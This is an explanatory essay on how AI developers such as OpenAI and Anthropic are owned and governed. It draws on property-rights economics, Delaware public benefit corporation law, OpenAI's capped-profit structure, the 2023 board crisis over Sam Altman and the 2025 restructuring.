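# Ownership and control structures for organisations developing advanced AI

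## What it means to own and control an AI developer

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in who owns them and who controls them. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake elect most of the board. Google and Meta do their AI work inside ordinary corporations, according to *AI Governance*, a survey of these arrangements by the venture investor Variant. "Ownership" is shorthand for a bundle of rights to elect directors, receive profit, veto particular decisions and change the rules. A company's founders can give those rights to different holders, and several AI developers have done so.

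*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces OpenAI's and Anthropic's choice of nontraditional governance structures to a worry that a company devoted only to profit will make unsafe decisions whenever those bring in more money. Much of the damage an AI system could do, from spreading disinformation to helping someone build a weapon, falls on people who neither own the developer nor buy from it. Economists call such costs externalities. Regulation is the usual remedy, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that regulators know enough to keep up, and governments in an arms race may not want to. This explains the interest in who inside the company decides to release a model, and what that person stands to gain or lose by it.

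### Control and profit

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006), which restates the approach of Hansmann's 1996 book *The Ownership of Enterprise*, defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control the firm and the right to its net earnings. Control rights are the rights to make or block an organisation's decisions, above all by electing and removing its directors. The right to net earnings is a residual claim, which covers whatever remains after the firm has paid staff, suppliers, lenders and everyone else with a fixed claim.

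Most firms give the right to control the firm and the right to its surplus to the same people, because someone who controls a firm but gets none of its surplus has little reason to increase it. But the two rights can be separated. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, observe that a company wanting part of another's profit can buy it by contract, and needs to take the other company over only if it wants control. An investor can therefore have a very large claim on an AI developer's profits but no vote, while a trustee with no claim on the profits holds the votes. Nonprofits are the extreme case because somebody controls them but nobody may take the surplus, so in Hansmann's terms they have no owners.

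Owners need not be investors. Hansmann calls everyone who supplies a firm or buys from it a patron, and finds that owners are nearly always patrons. Farmers own marketing cooperatives and policyholders own mutual insurers; an ordinary shareholder company is, on this view, a cooperative of people who supplied capital. Which group should own the firm depends on two kinds of cost. Patrons who don't own the firm incur costs when it can exploit them, perhaps because they cannot check quality or easily leave. Owners incur costs because they must watch the managers, bear risk and agree among themselves. The efficient owner is the group whose ownership minimises the total of these costs across all patrons. Hansmann expects competition to push firms towards that result.

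The total covers only patrons, so it excludes someone who never signed anything with the developer but suffers from a cyberattack that its AI model made possible. Competition may well produce ownership that suits everyone who deals with an AI company but leaves out the people the founders say they worry about.

### What contracts leave open

Control matters mainly because contracts cannot cover every situation in advance. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, build a theory of the firm on these gaps. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties spell out, and residual rights of control, which cover everything else, and they define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If new information makes a second print run profitable and the contract has no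 clause on it, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), the text of Hart's Nobel lecture, illustrates the consequences of such a gap. A power company builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but the contract permits ashy coal. The mine can then demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal because the plant has no good alternative, a problem economists call hold-up. A power company that foresees this may build somewhere less convenient, or it may buy the mine so that it can order clean coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But if it buys the mine, the mine's manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for better methods, because she needs permission to try them and may lose part of the gain.

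Hart and Moore illustrate the same logic with a numerical example. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that one customer, a tycoon, values at 240 when it is served on a particular yacht. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An even three-way split would give him only 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef needs to bargain only with the tycoon. An even split then gives him 120, which more than covers the 100. Skills and tastes are the same in both cases, and only the right to exclude others from the yacht changes hands. For an AI developer, the computing hardware and trained models correspond to the yacht.

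The theory implies that ownership gives less control over a company that depends on a few people. Hart notes that buying the mine is worth little if its manager is irreplaceable, since she can still refuse to work unless she is paid what she asks. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes a related argument about AI start-ups, which rely on scarce researchers and on a few large technology companies for resources. It calls such groups "superstakeholders" when they also hold a stake in future profits. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days.

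Hart's work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private prisons comes closest to the problem of harm to outsiders. Governments' contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene and health care in detail, but cover the use of force and the quality of guards poorly. A company can hire cheap, unskilled guards and keep the saving, while society bears the resulting violence. Release decisions at an AI developer raise a similar problem. Nobody can specify years ahead how much testing a model that does not yet exist will need, and the company keeps what it saves by testing less while other people bear the risk.

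A serious objection to this argument comes from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who showed that fully rational parties could do without ownership in models of this kind by writing into the contract a game of claims, challenges and fines that makes honesty the best strategy. Hart accepts the logic but replies that he knows of no real contract that works this way, and he concludes that people are less rational than the models assume. The case for residual control therefore rests partly on an observation about how people behave. That observation fits AI charters well, since their drafters are writing about technology they have not seen.

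### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either release it now or spend more time on safety work. The figures below are made up, and the last row adds an option that people often forget.

| Choice | Earnings | Expected harm to outsiders | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| Delay | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

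Delay is plainly the best of these. An owner who bears none of the harm compares 100 with 80 and releases anyway.

If the owner bears a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, releasing is worth 100 − 150*s* to the owner and delaying is worth 80 − 20*s*. Delay costs 20 in earnings and avoids 130 of harm, so the owner prefers it only if *s* is more than 20/130, about 15%. This threshold is fairly low, but it rises with competition. If delay cost 60 instead of 20, because a rival would take more of the customers, the owner would have to bear about 46% of the harm before preferring to delay. Limited liability weakens the incentive to avoid the worst accidents, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Once the harm exceeds what the company is worth, their share of it shrinks as the harm grows.

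Another approach is to give the decision to someone with no residual claim, such as a trustee on a fixed fee. She does not bear the loss of 20 from delay, which removes that incentive to release early. Her decision will depend instead on her conscience, her reputation and whoever can reappoint her. If she cares only about preventing harm, she will shelve the model rather than delay it, because an unreleased model harms nobody, and the world will be 60 worse off than it could have been. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise this worry about nonprofits, which they think could be too cautious and slow down large benefits. If she does not much care either way, she has no reason to spend months finding out whether the expected harm is 150 or 15, and she will approve what the managers propose.

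Suppose the trustee counts each unit of harm as worth *k* units of earnings, where the accurate figure is 1. She prefers delay to immediate release if *k* is above 0.15, and to shelving the model if *k* is below 4. So she can be nearly four times too cautious, or six times too lax, and still correctly choose delay. Real decisions may leave less room for error, and a real trustee would not know the numbers in the table.

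### The right to decide and the power to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They argue that how far the two coincide depends on how well informed the holder of formal authority is.

In their model a principal, such as a board, relies on an agent, such as a chief executive, to find projects. Each of them can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she is not, she accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blind could land her with something much worse. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Write *B* for what the principal gains from her own favourite project, and *α* for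 the fraction of that gain she can expect from the agent's favourite. Her expected payoff is then

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − the cost of her effort.

If a board understands 30% of the decisions before it and its managers understand 90%, the board's own preference prevails in 30% of cases. The managers' preference prevails in 90% of the remaining 70%, or 63% of all cases, even though the board has the legal right to make every decision.

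The formula also shows why a board cannot fix this just by trying harder. The better informed and better aligned its managers are, the less a board gains by investigating for itself, so a board that trusts its managers tends to stay uninformed. Close inspection also has a drawback, because managers who expect the board to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. Among the conditions that shift real authority down to managers, Aghion and Tirole list overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and authority split among several superiors. Part-time directors facing technical questions while a rival prepares its own release would easily meet the first two. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it.

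The main version of the model assumes that the agent's favourite project always does the principal at least some good, which can fail in AI safety. In the release example, managers who favour immediate release would choose a project with a result of −50 for a board that counts the harm. An uninformed board that suspects this should refuse. A guardian without good information can only approve everything or refuse everything, so access to the test results may help her more than another veto.

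### The legal forms

Founders allocate these rights through a few legal forms, most often under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, shareholders elect the board and vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the company's founding document. McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that the legal norm puts shareholders' financial return first when safety and profit conflict. In practice directors have some latitude, because courts do not second-guess decisions made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that calls a delay prudent is therefore fairly safe. Directors run into legal trouble when they openly put another goal ahead of shareholder value. Variant recounts that in 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the founders of Craigslist had used to try to protect the classified-advertising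 site's culture against eBay, a minority shareholder.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. But directors owe no duty to the people affected, and they satisfy their duty to the shareholders and the company if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how it has pursued the benefit, but it need not report publicly unless its charter or bylaws require it.

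Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For an AI developer worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need about $2 billion of stock if the company is private, but only $2 million, or 0.002% of the company, if it is listed. Shareholders who meet the threshold may still not sue, since taking up the cause of outsiders usually means asking the company to earn less.

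Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, and its courts first ruled on PBC directors' duties on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, describes a private PBC that raised money it needed from two existing investors, on terms that would increase their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the independent committee that had negotiated the deal. Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule called *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The court held that PBC directors have no duty to pursue shareholder value alone, and it dismissed the claims. The ruling gives real legal protection to a board that wants to turn down money for the sake of its purpose. However, the plaintiffs had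 complained about shareholders' financial interests, so the case did not test what happens to a board that neglects the purpose.

A company can also stop being a PBC. The Delaware Code's PBC subchapter sets no special vote for this, so the general rules on changing a charter apply, which according to Variant means a simple majority of shareholders. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists three changes in force since 1 August 2026, none of them in the PBC subchapter. A charter can require a larger majority, but few do. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all nineteen PBCs trading on US markets, in which only four required a heightened vote to weaken the mission, though thirteen of the others required one for different changes. Even a heightened vote protects only against changes its drafters anticipated. The charter of The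 Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a two-thirds rule that did not mention leaving the state, and in 2024 a court let the company move its legal home to Nevada on a simple majority.

Special share classes can be harder to undo. A company may issue multi-class shares, which carry different numbers of votes for the same economic stake. Founders keep control of Google and Meta this way. A company may also create a class that elects directors but has almost no claim on profit, like the one Anthropic's Trust holds. Variant explains that under Delaware law, a company cannot amend away the rights of a class unless that class votes to approve the change. A guardian who holds the whole class can therefore block an attempt to remove its powers, unless the charter gives other shareholders a way around that vote, as Anthropic's does.

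Nobody holds a residual claim on a nonprofit corporation. It may earn a surplus or own a company that earns one, but it must use the money for its purpose and cannot distribute it to private individuals. It has no shareholders to elect the board, so the sitting directors typically choose their successors. A nonprofit can still turn cost savings into higher salaries, as Hart mentions in connection with prisons. The ban on distributing profit also shuts out equity investors, which is a severe handicap in a business as capital-intensive as AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by placing a controller without shareholders above a company that can sell shares.

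Anthropic's controller is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, the founder, or settlor, gives property to trustees, who manage it for particular beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries can sue careless trustees. A purpose trust serves a declared aim and has no beneficiaries, so the settlor must name someone to enforce its terms, or a court will. *Amoral Drift* is sceptical of the enforcers Anthropic has chosen, which are the company itself and sufficiently large groups of its shareholders, because they might sue trustees who damage the company but presumably not trustees who let an unsafe and profitable plan go ahead.

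For a charity, the state can fill that gap. Typically only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue to enforce the directors' duties. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court in 2002 to stop the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey from selling the company, and two attorneys general set terms for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so they can oversee OpenAI through the foundation that controls it. A PBC with no charity above it is a for-profit company, and under the Delaware Code only its shareholders can sue over its balancing duty.

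## OpenAI from 2015 to 2023: a nonprofit board, capped profits and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, a technology investor, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) reasoned that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate on benefiting people. The founders wanted a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest if human-level AI came within reach. Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

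OpenAI says it received only about $130 million of the pledge, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article in *The Economist*. Musk, who gave an estimated $38 million to $44 million, left the board in February 2018. In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, researchers and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Because nonprofits cannot sell shares, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money and give staff something like start-up equity.

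The new arm had about 100 employees and was not working on commercial products, though OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years later. OpenAI hoped to work out how to earn a return only after building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

### How the nonprofit kept control

*Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces control from the nonprofit's board down to the operating company through four legal entities.

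| Entity | Role | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors, who elected and removed one another |
| OpenAI GP LLC | Manager of the two companies below | OpenAI, Inc., its only member |
| OpenAI LP | Partnership for investors and employees, and majority owner of the operating company | OpenAI GP LLC, as general partner |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Operating company, with Microsoft as minority owner | OpenAI GP LLC, as manager |

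In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and the limited partners only supply money. The charity owned all of the general partner, so its control did not depend on its share of the business. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that the charity's economic interest was 50% or less. Microsoft came to hold 49% of the operating company but had no seat on the board.

Investors and employees agreed by contract that OpenAI's mission came before their returns, and the operating company advised investors in its paperwork to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Not For Private Gain, a campaign that later opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, says the operating company also changed its fiduciary duties by contract to match those of the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote where investors'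 interests might conflict with the mission.

Tax law also gave OpenAI a reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. Aprill and colleagues cite a federal appeals case on a hospital charity, in which the court presumed that a partnership mainly serves charitable purposes if the charity keeps control. Giving investors control could have put OpenAI's tax exemption at risk. Fried and Reiter (2026) conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that OpenAI's nonprofit status probably required directors who could override investors. On that account, the directors' power came from OpenAI's decision in 2015 to be a charity and was not designed for a company with investors.

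### The profit cap

OpenAI capped what each investor could earn and assigned everything above the cap to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch used at the time.

| Earnings on a $10 million stake | To the investor | To the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | 0 |
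| $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

The cap was partly a way to share the gains from AGI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that the cap was also meant to remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose the $10 million stake will earn $1 billion for certain if OpenAI delays a model, while an early release offers an even chance of $3 billion or nothing. An investor without a cap expects $1.5 billion from the early release and prefers it. An investor with the cap expects only $500 million from it, because the nonprofit would take everything above $1 billion, and so prefers delay. But if all the earnings are ten times smaller, the cap never applies and both investors prefer the early release. A cap of 100 times could therefore restrain investors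 only after the company had become extraordinarily successful.

OpenAI never published a full list of later caps. In 2019 it said it would negotiate the cap with each investor in advance and expected lower multiples in future rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". *The Economist* reported a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap would grow about sixfold in ten years, so an investor who waits long enough may never reach it.

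More evidence came out in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California. GeekWire reported on a Microsoft board memo from January 2023 that projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, with a footnote about a 20% annual increase from 2025. If $92 billion was Microsoft's cap, the multiple was about seven, which fits Altman's remark. However, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg, 2026) described the figure as a goal, and the terms for most other investors remain unknown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that all the caps together came to about $272 billion. OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary stock in October 2025.

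### The promise to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles for pursuing the mission that investors agreed to put first. In it OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

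OpenAI said it was worried that the late stages of AI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If one of two leading developers drops out and lends its staff to the other, the remaining developer can take more time. In 2019 OpenAI added that it would merge with a rival in that position even if its own investors received little or nothing.

The promise would be hard to enforce. OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values and had a better-than-even chance of success, and to do so it would need to know about work that competitors keep secret. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. A laboratory that has fallen behind also has a reason to find fault with the leader's values, since its staff and investors lose money if it steps aside. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI omitted the promise from a new set of principles in April 2026, although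 the Charter on its website still contained the clause in June.

### November 2023

In 2019 the nonprofit's board had eight members, five of whom did not work for OpenAI. By November 2023 it had six. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was chair and a senior executive, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The three independents could no longer outvote the three executives, so they needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman.

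At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman and learned that he had lost his job and his board seat. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its public statement was that a board review had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors' work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company; he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including the director of research. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had about a minute's notice of the announcement, according to a report cited by Fortune (2023).

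California Insider reported, from documents shown at the trial, that by Saturday Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ OpenAI's staff. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were lobbying for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating with the board. According to Fried and Reiter, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company collapse could not be their duty, and one of them replied that "[t]he destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

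Sutskever testified that, after the dismissal, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). The plan resembled what the Charter envisages, though Reuters does not report any witness making that connection.

Murati worked to bring Altman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff, the four directors called Altman's removal the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

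On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal. The staff also had money at stake, because before the dismissal OpenAI had been arranging a sale of existing shares, including employees' shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion. By Saturday the press had reported that the sale was in jeopardy.

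On the night of 21 to 22 November, the board gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. OpenAI began an internal investigation into his conduct, and he did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined the board as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it later gave up.

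Microsoft also had some influence over who would join the new board. In a text thread with Altman that week, Microsoft's chief technology officer gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. GeekWire reported the exchange after the court released the names. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director.

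### What the directors have said since

The board explained its decision poorly at the time, and the fullest accounts come from the 2026 trial. Toner said there was "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026) and described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley gave similar reasons in a recorded deposition (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She added that senior managers had brought complaints to the board, and that the nonprofit structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

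Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he assembled a 52-page document of evidence in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He and Murati had long discussed removing Altman. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

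These witnesses had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending their votes, and Murati and Sutskever had since founded competing companies. Sutskever also had a reason not to damage OpenAI, because he still held a stake in it worth about $7 billion. But they agreed on the main complaint, which matches the reason the board published on the first day. KTVU reported that the judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict in Altman's favour and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's change from charity to business, so the outcome does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

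Toner wrote soon after Altman's dismissal that the board had acted because it could not supervise the company effectively, and that it had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Her account contradicts the common view that the dismissal was a vote to slow AI down, although she had clashed with Altman over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, and some directors reportedly worried that he was expanding too fast. Safety still mattered to the board's judgment, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot check the safety of a release.

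### Why Altman came back

One explanation is that the structure was faulty because it gave the board the right to make decisions but not the means to enforce them. The directors got their information through Altman, whom they were supposed to supervise. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Microsoft supplied the computing power and could have withheld it. Aprill and colleagues conclude that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge.

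That conclusion describes the eventual outcome better than the first few days, when the structure did let the board override investors. The dismissal took effect at once, and the board appointed two interim chief executives without investors' consent. No investor had a vote that could have blocked these decisions.

Others blame the directors for using their power badly. Nadella told the court that a director should have called him beforehand and that he could not get clear answers afterwards, and he called the episode "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. He was not neutral, but the record supports part of the criticism. After a year of preparation and with 52 pages of evidence, the board gave the public a single vague reason. It chose an interim chief executive who wanted her predecessor back, and within three days one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal withdrew support.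 Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, suggests that OpenAI's structure and its grand statements of mission may also have made it harder for directors to know what their duty of loyalty required.

Fried and Reiter argue that the dismissal achieved the opposite of what the directors wanted. It nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman stayed while most of the directors left. Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports counted among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left too. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams in 2024. Some of this might have happened anyway, and Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened the departures. They also doubt that directors appointed by investors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right,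 since the investors supported Altman, but that support is weak evidence about whether he was misleading the board.

Better preparation might have kept Microsoft on the board's side. On the day Altman was dismissed, Nadella publicly backed Murati and her team. According to The American Bazaar, he later testified that he was very worried about employees leaving en masse. He seems to have mainly wanted to keep the staff together, under whoever could lead them. If the board had kept its employees, it would probably have kept Microsoft too, so the outcome depended mostly on the staff.

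A fuller explanation might not have won over the staff. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman as well as anyone, and both signed the letter. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction. Once most of the staff seemed ready to leave, even someone who agreed with the board had little reason to stay.

This supports a third explanation, that the structure worked as designed and the board lost to people who were free to leave. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that for-profit rivals can attract a nonprofit's engineers with higher pay or the chance to build better systems sooner. Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go together. If they had gone, the directors would still have had legal control of the company's contracts and models, but few of the people who knew how to improve them. The staff only threatened to leave, and nobody knows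 how many of the 700 who signed the letter would have done so. Aprill and colleagues add that the letter would have been more persuasive if the signatories had not stood to profit from the company's valuation. Loyalty to Altman and the prospect of a payout were both reasons to want him back, and we cannot tell from the letter which mattered more.

The third explanation fits the evidence best, though the 2019 design contributed to the result. OpenAI gave its staff equity-like stakes to compete for talent, which created a large group with a financial interest in the company's growth and no obligation to stay. The voting rule for conflicts of interest covered directors, but no similar rule limited the pressure employees could put on them.

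The three independent directors could still have refused to let Altman return. After Sutskever changed sides, they still held three of the board's four seats. They owned no equity, and neither the staff nor the investors had any legal power to remove them. Refusing would probably have led to the company's collapse, which one of them had said might be consistent with the mission. They chose instead to give up two of their three seats and let him return.

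## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the terms set by two attorneys general

The directors who took over after November 2023 inherited the old legal structure. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the press reported in September 2024 that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI published its plan that December. The operating company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run its own business, while the nonprofit would keep a minority of the shares and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it could not otherwise raise the capital it needed.

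To restructure, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to sue, though it did not need a licence. Delaware had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, and California because the nonprofit holds charitable assets in the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, before OpenAI had announced any restructuring, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

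Outside critics pressed both attorneys general to stop the plan. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, not to build it, and that the nonprofit could not give up control without violating its duty to the public. In May, OpenAI changed course. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office in a letter that its board had decided, after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, to keep the nonprofit in control.

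OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from a takeover bid by Musk. The *Financial Times* had reported in February that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against one.

The May plan did not satisfy the critics. Not For Private Gain objected that directors of an ordinary PBC have no duty to put the mission first, so the nonprofit's control would be weaker unless the company's charter imposed one. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two attorneys general to reject a proposal to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms. Bonta's office signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

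### The cap exchanged for shares

OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that at closing the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. All of them now own ordinary stock that rises and falls with the company's value. In return for its shares, the Foundation gave up its right to everything above the investors' profit caps.

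Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns and on caps it has never fully disclosed. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It treats each valuation as the total OpenAI will one day pay its owners. For the old structure, it assumes that the nonprofit had a 2% share of ordinary payouts, as the press reported in 2023, and that the caps totalled $272 billion, Matt Levine's estimate. The third column assumes the caps grow at the reported 20% a year for ten years, to about $1,684 billion.

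| Future valuation | Foundation's share under the old structure, caps fixed | Old structure, caps after ten years' growth | New structure, 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $65 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,733 billion | $350 billion | $520 billion |

If OpenAI is worth $250 billion, the investors never reach their caps, so the Foundation does far better with shares than under the old structure. At $2 trillion with fixed caps, the old structure would have given the Foundation everything above $272 billion, and by taking shares it has given up more than two-thirds of that. If the caps had kept growing, shares are the better deal even at $2 trillion. The old structure pays the Foundation more than shares do above about $360 billion with fixed caps, and above about $2.2 trillion with growing caps. The deal valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so the critics' financial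 case is strong if the caps were fixed and much weaker if they were growing.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant pays more the further the price is above that mark. OpenAI has not published the number of shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report on a tax filing in which the Foundation valued its stock at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. A tenfold rise from the closing price implies a company worth about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares, so the warrant would add nothing in either row of the table.

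The Foundation can also use its shares much sooner than it could have received money from the caps, which would have paid it nothing until investors had earned their full return. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion, initially for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks.

The drawback is that the Foundation now has a large financial interest in the company it controls. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value costs the Foundation about $1.3 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant in particular rewards speed and could bias decisions on releasing models. The directors cannot keep the money themselves, so it influences them less than it would a shareholder, but it funds everything else the Foundation wants to do.

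### What the memorandum grants

Most of the Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock in OpenAI Group. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone can appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds this stock. Only that board can decide to give the stock up.

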